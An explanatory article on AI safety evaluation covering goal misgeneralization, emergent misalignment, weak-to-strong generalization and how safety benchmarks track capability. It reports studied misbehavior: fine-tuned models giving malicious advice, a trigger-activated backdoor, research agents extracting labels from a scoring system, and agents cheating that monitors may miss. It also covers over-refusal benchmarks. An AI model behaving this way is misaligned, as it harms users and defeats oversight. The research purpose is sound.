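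All 8 points matter to someone choosing between the two models, but only the 1 point is evidence that the new method did more than raise accuracy. That point may be due to chance, since the margin of error on a 72 percent score is about 0.9 points with 10,000 test images. One of the video test sets in the study had only 1,109 images, which would make the margin about 2.6 points.

A positive remainder doesn't guarantee a better model either. Some models in the study had been through adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image. On a test that picks the worst of several similar video frames, these models scored 6.7 points above the line on average. But when the comparison was limited to one common architecture, their accuracy on the shifted images was 8.5 points lower than that of the same architecture without adversarial training.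 They had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the line predicted a very low score on the shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a method is added to a given model, and they expect a useful method to improve both this and the remainder.

Most robustness techniques did not raise models above the line on natural shifts, including many techniques that worked on artificial shifts such as added noise or simulated fog. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. Across four natural shifts, a model trained on 11,000 image categories scored 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram photographs scored 1.5 points above it. But quantity alone was not enough. Of two models trained on the same 300 million images at Google, one scored 1.1 points above the line and the other 0.23 below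 it.

Later work largely supports the importance of varied data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) summarizes several studies in which pretraining on huge, diverse datasets made models do better on unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, usually improves results on data similar to that used in the fine-tuning. But fine-tuned models often do badly on unfamiliar data, sometimes worse than the original model with simple prompting. Researchers have reduced this loss by averaging the weights of several models or by fine-tuning only some layers. Since most safety training is a form of fine-tuning, a developer who adds it should check that it hasn't made the model less reliable elsewhere.

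Effective robustness can separate one kind of skill from another, but it can't detect a wrong goal. An image classifier only has to name what is in the picture, whereas an agent can competently do something nobody wanted.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game.

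In training, the coin was always at the far right. The reward correctly described what the designers wanted, but "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every level, so training favored neither. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, often without picking up the coin.

They separately counted runs where the agent died or got stuck, which they called capability failures, and runs where it reached the end but missed the coin, which they called goal misgeneralization. A total success rate would have combined the two.

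Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and got the same result. They also found that when the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20 percent of each training level, the agent learned to go for it anywhere in the test levels, even far outside that range. Langosco and colleagues likewise found that the error became rarer as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels.

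More varied training therefore corrected the agent's goal as well as improving its skill, which is the best evidence here for the optimistic view of generalization. But the variation has to separate the right goal from the wrong one. A developer could add thousands of levels with new enemies and scenery, and the agent would become a better runner without learning anything about the coin. CoinRun's designers knew which feature to vary, but in a task like giving good medical advice, a huge number of features happen to accompany good answers in training, and nobody has a list of them.

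Even in CoinRun, the success rate can make an agent seem to have mostly learned the intended goal when it may not have. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always on the right. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still collected it in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent, included to show the rate without coin-seeking, collected it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent may have gained the extra 3.63 points just by getting killed or stuck less often. The agents' behavior was more informative than the score. A second agent, trained with a method meant to correct the goal, turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

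Whether an agent's goal is wrong depends on what its designers intended. In one of Langosco and colleagues' maze tasks, an agent collected gems when it could have collected lines, which is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines. Anyone claiming that a system generalizes well therefore has to state the intended goal in enough detail to settle such cases. Langosco and colleagues deliberately built this ambiguity into small games, so their results show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how common it is in large systems.

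### Narrow training that spreads

In CoinRun, the agent carried one learned goal into new levels. Language models can generalize much more broadly from narrow training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested hiring a killer when asked what to do about a tiresome husband. The researchers first reported this effect in 2025, in *Emergent Misalignment*. They call it "emergent," the field's word for unexpected behaviors found only in sufficiently large or capable models.

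To measure it, they asked eight open-ended questions many times and had another copy of GPT-4o score each answer for harm, leaving out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original model never did. The rate depends heavily on the questions, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that it was only 6 percent on a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

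Control models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Since the insecure code was the same, Betley and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the apparent intent behind it. They also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. This model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

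Trained restraints, such as refusals, behaved differently from aims. The insecure-code models generally still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to stop refusing such requests complied with them but did not show the same broad misalignment. A safety test that only counts refusals of requests for bomb instructions could therefore pass a model that volunteers dangerous advice to a user who says they are bored.

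The effect was stronger in more capable models, which complicates the claim that better generalization is safer. It was nearly absent in the weaker models Betley and colleagues tested, but appeared about 20 percent of the time in GPT-4o and about 50 percent in the newer GPT-4.1. They also cite others' work on open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, where larger models had higher rates in every family except Google's Gemma. A model that is better at drawing general conclusions from a few thousand examples may also be more likely to draw a harmful one.

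The trend is less firm than those figures suggest. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 differ in more than capability, and the result depends on how researchers pose the questions. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python code, like the training examples, misalignment rose in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected. Part of the gap between weak and strong models may therefore reflect how far the effect spreads beyond the training format, rather than whether it occurs. Betley and colleagues also warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

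Developers can't easily avoid the problem by stopping training early. In an open coding model, skill at writing insecure code began to improve before a rise in misalignment became detectable, at around 40 training steps. But both kept rising afterwards, and the model had begun to become misaligned by the time it fully learned the task.

### What the follow-up experiments add

Other narrow datasets have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. The researchers then tried to repair the model by adjusting its internal activity toward honesty. Two versions of this raised the honesty score to 79.4 and 74.6 percent, but reduced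 the rate of misaligned answers only to 24.2 and 20.8 percent. The honesty test alone would have made the repaired model look better than the original, even though it still gave misaligned answers to at least one question in five.

A single misalignment rate can mislead in the same way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately, and finds that models with the same overall rate can have different mixes of these behaviors. The benchmark also compares each model with a similar one fine-tuned on harmless data, which helps separate real misalignment from the general damage fine-tuning can do.

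Researchers only partly understand why the lesson spreads. One explanation is that training data serves as evidence about what kind of author the model should imitate, and an author who quietly plants security flaws is probably malicious in other ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports strong support for this. It identifies directions in the model's internal activity that existed before the fine-tuning. Removing them from the activity throughout training cut the misalignment rate from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate as high as 45.4 percent. Removing the same directions from the weight updates left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.6 percent, which counts against the rival idea that the spread is an accidental by-product of those updates.

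*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* adds that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that the broad solution is more stable and efficient. It also mentions a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment spreads unevenly across questions. A model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards, so developers may eventually be able to forecast where the effects of narrow training will spread.

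Good lessons may spread as easily as bad ones. Betley and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which brief training on harmless examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when those examples came from a different narrow field. In that study, the broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75 percent of the coding examples were insecure, so a company whose data is mostly sound is less likely to cause it by accident. Strong generalization can help or harm depending on what the training examples imply, so how widely a model generalizes is not by itself a measure of safety.

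### Weak-to-strong generalization

Human feedback works when people can tell good behavior from bad, but a more capable system might write a million lines of code that nobody can check. Some researchers hope generalization can solve this problem. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied an analogous problem, using a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the more capable system.

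They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples and fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same large model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between the small model and the ceiling that the large model covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

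With a supervisor score of 60 percent, a student score of 75 percent and a ceiling of 90 percent, PGR is 15/30, or 50 percent. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of zero.

The students were models from the GPT-4 family. In almost every setting they outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Best improvement |
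|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Training the student to trust its own confident answers raised PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size helped, mostly for larger students |
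| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Further training on the text of the answers added about 10 to 20 points |

The case for calling this safety research is that a large model may already have the knowledge needed to judge AI behavior. A model that can write complicated code can probably detect, to some extent, whether that code contains a back door. Developers then need to get the model to output its own assessment instead of a prediction of what its supervisor would say, without having to teach it to recognize back doors. Burns and colleagues list judgments worth eliciting this way, including whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true and whether a model followed its instructions. A classifier that made such judgments reliably could supervise systems that people can't.

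The opposite reading is that the method draws out capability of any kind. OpenAI's 2023 announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, appeared under the heading "Safety" and reported that a small model could "elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities." Chess puzzles have nothing to do with harm, and a company would want higher accuracy on language tasks for commercial reasons. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues set out a related objection to research on supervising superhuman systems in general. Once human labels are no longer good enough to improve models, developers will need better supervision to keep making progress, so this research may be capabilities work for that later stage. Ren and colleagues list this objection among "dubious intuitive arguments" for and against the field, and want measurements to decide the matter.

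The 2023 study measured only accuracy, so it establishes a capability result. Whether that result becomes a safety gain depends on the task. Suppose a weak supervisor flags 60 of 100 dangerous programs, the ceiling is 90, and the student flags 78. PGR is 60 percent, and the number of dangerous programs that get through falls from 40 to 22. If the task is writing dangerous programs, the same PGR means more harm. The method also did worst at predicting human preferences, the task closest to how developers actually align models.

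Burns and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether the result will carry over to human supervisors. Their large models were not especially good at imitating small ones, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But future models may be excellent at predicting what a person would say, because they learn from human writing. To test the effect of easy imitation, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to every question, which made copying trivial. On the language tasks, PGR fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 80 percent to 4.6 percent with the confidence method. Such a student has all the skill it needs but learns the wrong goal, which is to say what the supervisor would say.

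### What researchers have learned since 2023

The basic effect is real. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the language experiments and found a PGR above zero on all but four of its datasets. But the effect weakens under the conditions that matter most for safety. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image models on corrupted pictures and found that the student did worse than its weak teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a teacher its own size than with one of 1.5 billion. If that pattern holds, people may have the most trouble supervising the systems that are furthest beyond them in ability.

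The most striking result since then came from AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a project at Anthropic in which two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods to predict preferences between chat answers. Their best PGR was 23 percent. Nine Claude agents working in parallel then reached 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000.

Measured by PGR, this nearly solves the problem for one task and one pair of small models. The highest-scoring method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks the agents hadn't used to develop it, but a second method worked on mathematics and failed on code. When the researchers tried another of the agents' best methods on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. They suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well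 enough, so the result is weak evidence that the method can't scale.

Some of the agents' high scores on other tasks had nothing to do with supervision. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had set aside harder problems to catch methods that only worked on familiar data, but on mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data passed that test too, because the harder problems contained the same patterns. Testing on unfamiliar data is therefore not enough to catch a shortcut that also works on that data.

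### A setting where the two goals look different

A reader who hears that a system generalizes well should ask for a test in which a system competently pursuing the intended goal would behave differently from one competently pursuing a wrong goal. Moving the coin provided such a test for CoinRun. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) provided one for methods that try to get true answers from a language model with few or no correct labels.

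One of Canavan and colleagues' datasets consists of political claims. Sorting them by truth gives a different result from sorting them by political leaning, so the results show which feature a method has found. Most methods sorted the claims by political leaning, even though the prompt clearly specified truth, because leaning was more prominent inside the model. On a second dataset, of online comments, most methods picked up toxicity instead of the feature specified in the prompt. They did not test weak-to-strong training itself, though some weak-to-strong methods rely on a similar preference for confident answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in tasks where nobody has correct labels to check against.

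To build a test like this, a developer must first name a wrong goal that would have earned just as much reward in training. For a chatbot trained on user ratings, one such goal is pleasing the user. The developer then needs situations where the two goals conflict, such as a user who hopes to hear that a spreading rash is harmless. The developer should report how often the system competently pursued the wrong goal separately from how often it failed to function competently, as in this invented example of two systems on 100 unfamiliar tasks.

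| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves the intended goal | 60 | 60 |
| Gets stuck or breaks down | 35 | 5 |
| Competently achieves the wrong goal | 5 | 35 |

Both systems score 60 percent. If they also score the same on familiar tasks, their effective robustness is identical. But further gains in skill could remove most of A's failures and hardly any of B's. B's failures are also harder to notice because B appears to be working.

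The table also needs a baseline because a system can achieve the intended goal by accident while pursuing another, as the CoinRun agent's 59 percent showed. A pass rules out only the wrong goals that someone thought to test for. Testers have a better chance of exposing a goal nobody had in mind if they vary many features of the situation independently, including some with no obvious connection to the task.

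## Comparing models: separating safety scores from general capability

Outsiders can rarely compare the same model with and without a safety method, because they don't have both versions. A hospital choosing a chatbot has to compare finished products from several companies, whose models differ in size, data and safety training. Each product comes with a safety score, but the one with the highest score may be the safest or only the most capable.

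For image classifiers, effective robustness deals with this problem by subtracting the score that ordinary accuracy predicts from the classifier's actual score. Language models have no single test of general capability, so researchers first have to combine many tests into one measure.

### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues began with a table with one row for each model and one column for each capability test. Their main results use 26 chat models and 12 tests, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate the others.

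They then reduced each row to a single number with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. That weighted sum is called the first principal component, and its value for a given model is the model's capability score:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. With only two tests, whose results tend to rise and fall together, both weights would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both tests would score 1.41, and a model one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second would score 0. In the study, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

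The researchers reversed some of the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by safety score, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models tend to score as less safe.

The first principal component accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the chat models' capability results. The score leaves out the other 29 percent, which includes differences such as being good at mathematics but weak at medicine. A simple average of the 12 tests would have been easier to explain. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the researchers' own post about the study, adamk replies that the principal component gives more weight to tests that separate the models well, but suspects that an average would give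 very similar results.

As a cross-check, the study also compared safety scores with the amount of computation used in training, which doesn't depend on the choice of capability tests. Where no published figure existed, it estimated this amount as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For most of the safety tests, the correlation was similar to the one with capability scores.

### Results for the chat models of 2024

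*Safetywashing* gives correlations as percentages, so 82.2 percent is the same as 0.822. The table shows some of its results for chat models.

| Test | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | More correct answers about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
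| MT-Bench | Answers closer to what people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | More equal treatment by age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | More resistance to prompts designed to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful behavior in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (chemistry, cybersecurity, biology) | Less knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

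For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. By that standard, a company could have raised its ETHICS or TruthfulQA score by training a larger model about as reliably as it could have raised its scores on ordinary capability tests. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability.

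ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality but give opposite results. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize a moral consideration, which a knowledgeable but dishonest person could also do. MACHIAVELLI records what an agent does when harmful behavior helps it win a game. The researchers suggest that tests of knowledge may generally track capability more closely than tests of behavior do, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it.

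The study calls any correlation under 40 percent "low," which can mislead when the figure is negative. Sycophancy (−66.8 percent) correlates slightly more strongly with capability than Chatbot Arena (62.1 percent), a public vote on models' answers. But larger models do worse on sycophancy, so nobody could present a larger model as an improvement on that test. The WMDP result follows almost directly from the scoring. The test consists of questions on hazardous subjects, and wrong answers count as safe, so a model with no knowledge of those subjects scores very well.

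These figures are for models more than two years old, and such correlations can change. When TruthfulQA was new, larger models did worse on it because they had learned more common misconceptions, but the trend reversed as models grew further.

### When one score mixes two properties

A safety score can end up measuring accuracy, as happens with calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A common measure of calibration is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

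Suppose model A always states 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time. Model B always states 90 percent and is right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ:

A: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

B: 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09

For a model with constant confidence c that is right a share a of the time, the Brier score equals (a − c)² + a(1 − a). Only the first term measures calibration. The second, called refinement, shrinks as accuracy rises from 50 percent toward 100. If B were underconfident and always stated 75 percent, its score would be 0.0225 + 0.09, or 0.1125. It would still easily beat A, although A's confidence is exactly right and B's is off by 15 points.

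*Safetywashing* confirms this pattern in real models. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error, the square root of the first term alone, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5 and 15.2 percent.

The Brier score works well for comparing two versions of one model. If a method corrects B's confidence from 75 to 90 percent without changing its answers, the whole drop from 0.1125 to 0.09 comes from better calibration. Researchers could therefore keep the score and agree to use it only on a fixed model. Ren, Basart and colleagues think such norms are too weak, because once a test becomes popular, researchers face strong pressure to improve the score by any means. They cite research on corrupted images, where early measures controlled for general accuracy but later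 work moved away from them. They prefer measures that exclude accuracy by design.

Such a measure can still give a useless model a good score. A program that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and always claims 50 percent confidence has no calibration error. Calibration error and accuracy therefore need to be reported side by side.

### Honesty and accuracy

TruthfulQA similarly mixes two properties. A model's false answer may reflect a false belief or contradict a correct one. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the second kind of failure separately in *The MASK Benchmark*.

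Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model about it three times neutrally, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement. If the model's statement under pressure contradicts its belief, the researchers count it as a lie. If its belief contradicts the facts, they count it as an inaccuracy, which doesn't affect the honesty score.

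Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of training computation (a correlation of 87.3 percent), while honesty fell (−59.9 percent). Ten leading models of the time lied on between 26.6 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0 percent (Grok 2) of examples. A company that reported only accuracy on such questions could have presented a larger model as more truthful when it was no less likely to lie.

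The scoring may account for part of the fall in honesty. The honesty score is 100 percent minus the share of lies, and under this definition a model can't lie about a fact if it has no consistent belief about it. Suppose a small model has beliefs about 60 of 100 facts, a large one has beliefs about 90, and each lies about half of the facts it has beliefs about. The small model tells 30 lies and scores 70 percent, while the large one tells 45 and scores 55 percent. The large model scores lower only because it has more beliefs. Dividing the number of lies by the number of beliefs would remove this effect.

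Even so, the benchmark supports the main point that higher accuracy is not evidence of greater honesty. The automated scoring is also reasonably reliable. When the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated ones 86.4 percent of the time.

### Scores that reward the wrong behavior

Two audits from 2026 looked more closely at what common safety scores reward. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety tests for AI agents, using up to 22 models. One of the tests, R-Judge, gives a model 571 records of what agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records it catches):

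F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.690. This is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A model that caught 40 percent of the unsafe records and never labeled a safe one unsafe would have an F1 of only 0.57.

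Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, avoids this problem. The program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.5, and the careful model gets 0.7.

The choice of score also changed how closely R-Judge appeared to track capability. Its correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model correctly recognized. A claim that R-Judge tracks capability is therefore incomplete unless it names the score.

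Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 capability and safety benchmarks on 53 models and analyzed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They tested whether each benchmark ranked models similarly to others on the same stated subject. BBQ, a test of social bias, did not. Its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average absolute correlation of 0.15 (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23).

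One of the BBQ items they quote shows how this can happen. In it, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John," but so might a model that reasons poorly. Better reasoning would correct the second model's answer without making the first model less biased.

Desai and colleagues didn't subtract general ability before comparing the benchmarks, so BBQ may reflect general capability rather than reasoning in particular. Either way, higher BBQ accuracy is weak evidence of less bias, yet it is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

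The method can still distinguish a safety test from a capability test. For example, OR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, was much closer to other tests of over-refusal than to tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

BBQ also shows that a warning from a benchmark's creators may not prevent misuse. The passages for half of its questions contain the answer, and the creators included these questions as a control. *Safetywashing* found that scores on them had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, compared with −37.3 percent for the ambiguous questions. The paper criticizes Google DeepMind for reporting scores on the control questions as a safety measure.

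### Whether safety tests agree with one another

If several tests measured one property called safety, they would rank models in roughly the same order. Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks on the same subject agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Many correlations among tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content were near or below zero.

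A test's format can affect how it ranks models more than its subject does. BBQ's gender-bias ranking was closer to its own race-bias ranking than to the gender-bias rankings from other tests. More generally, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Tests in which a language model grades free-text answers formed a separate group. A company whose models write in a style that the grader scores highly could therefore do well on several safety tests with different subjects.

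Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied the overlap with a technique from educational testing. They collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, accounting for how difficult and informative each question was. For the 134 models with complete scores, they looked for a few underlying factors that could explain the pattern of abilities.

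A single factor explained 47 percent of the variation, and three explained 77 percent. The researchers called the three factors "refusal strictness," "truthfulness" and "contextual harm." Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so a model that refuses more harmful requests isn't generally more truthful. Refusal strictness and contextual harm had a correlation of 0.65, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot settle whether two or three factors describe the data best.

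These results make an average safety score hard to interpret. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlated at 0.89. Both had strong negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look suspicious. Suppose an index averages three tests of refusal and one of over-refusal. A useless model that refuses everything scores 100 on each refusal test and 0 on the over-refusal test, for an average of 75. A useful model that refuses 70 percent of the harmful requests and answers 90 percent of the harmless ones gets the same average.

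Two safety tests can disagree without either being flawed, because an agent can be good at recognizing danger in a record and still carry out a harmful task when asked. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues tested on three of the agent benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last at recognizing harmless records in R-Judge, where it called 96 percent of them unsafe. Buyers would rank the model very differently depending on which score they treated as a general measure of safety.

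Llama-3.1-8B may also have come first because it is less capable. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so lower capability can raise a model's safety score, which is the reverse of the problem with TruthfulQA.

### How much depends on the models

Wang and colleagues' early audit results, from seven models, suggested a trade-off. Models that recognized more of the harmless records in R-Judge seemed to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

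Even when two scores are unrelated, chance typically produces a rank correlation of about 1/√(n − 1) in a panel of n models, which is 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.16 for 40. The real uncertainty is usually larger, because the formula assumes that models are independent, while those from the same developer share data and training methods. Removing one developer at a time from the panel of 18 gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39.

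The correlation between capability and safe behavior changed more in fictional scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone or leak information. It was −0.44 across the original 21 models, which would suggest that more capable agents are more dangerous. The researchers then added newer models. The correlation was +0.07 across the 19 added models with usable results, and −0.16 across all 40 models.

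The 95 percent interval for the change between the two panels ran from −0.25 to +0.78, so the results are consistent with no change. Wang and colleagues had also predicted that the interval around the new estimate would exclude −0.44, but it included that value. A critic would overstate the evidence by citing the first panel to show that capability makes agents less safe, as would a company by citing the second to show that the problem had gone away.

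The study's firmest positive result was a correlation of 0.72 (interval 0.17 to 0.97) between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks, after adjusting for capability. This result has a similar limit, because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. Their agreement suggests they measure this consistently, not that either measures safety in general.

### How widely models of similar ability differ

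In tests by Wang and colleagues, models of similar capability often differed in safety, so capability doesn't by itself determine safety. Nova-Pro and Mistral-Large scored 47 and 44 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On AgentHarm, where 1 is the safest possible score, Nova-Pro scored 0.75 and Mistral-Large 0.24. Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B were even closer on GPQA, at 49 and 50 percent. But on InjecAgent, which tests whether agents follow instructions planted by an attacker, Qwen resisted 92 percent of the attacks and Llama 31 percent, counting only valid outputs.

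AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis (2025), measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The firm calls this the hallucination rate and defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those where it admitted it didn't know.

A low rate doesn't require much capability. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in the Artificial Analysis ranking, at 1 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67 percent. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the accuracy.

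The test's main score combines the two and has the same weakness as the Brier score. It adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores refusals to answer. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on 20, and another gets 45 right and guesses wrongly on 5. Both score 40, but the first gives its users four times as many wrong answers. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* described a real case in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro led the ranking mainly because it was accurate.

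Scores from different versions of the test are not comparable either. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Someone comparing an old model's score from before the removal with a new model's score from after it could mistake the effect of the changed questions for a difference in reliability.

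Some comparisons also depend on how well the tester can detect bad behavior. The UK AI Security Institute measures how often agents cheat in its tests, either by breaking an explicit rule or by going beyond what the task allows. It uses a language model to monitor for cheating and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If stronger models hide their cheating better, a monitor like this will make them look safer than they are.

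A model's safety seems to depend on its developer as well as its capability. On their larger panel, Wang and colleagues adjusted safety rankings for capability and compared seven developers that each had at least three models. Differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and for more than half of it in jailbreak resistance. Each developer contributed few models, and the study can't show what caused the differences, but they are consistent with training choices affecting safety independently of general ability.

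### What a correlation can establish

A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. False medical answers harm people whether or not the next model will give fewer of them. adamk and colleagues argue that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that persist or get worse as models improve, because ordinary commercial work will reduce the rest. They also hope to find training methods that tie more safety properties to capability. If they succeeded, the correlations would rise as a result of safety work.

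A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety test is valid. Random scores would also be unrelated to capability, as would scores on a test of something irrelevant to harm, such as how often a model uses semicolons. *Safetywashing* makes this point about its own results, and notes that low correlations for bias tests don't show that their data is good.

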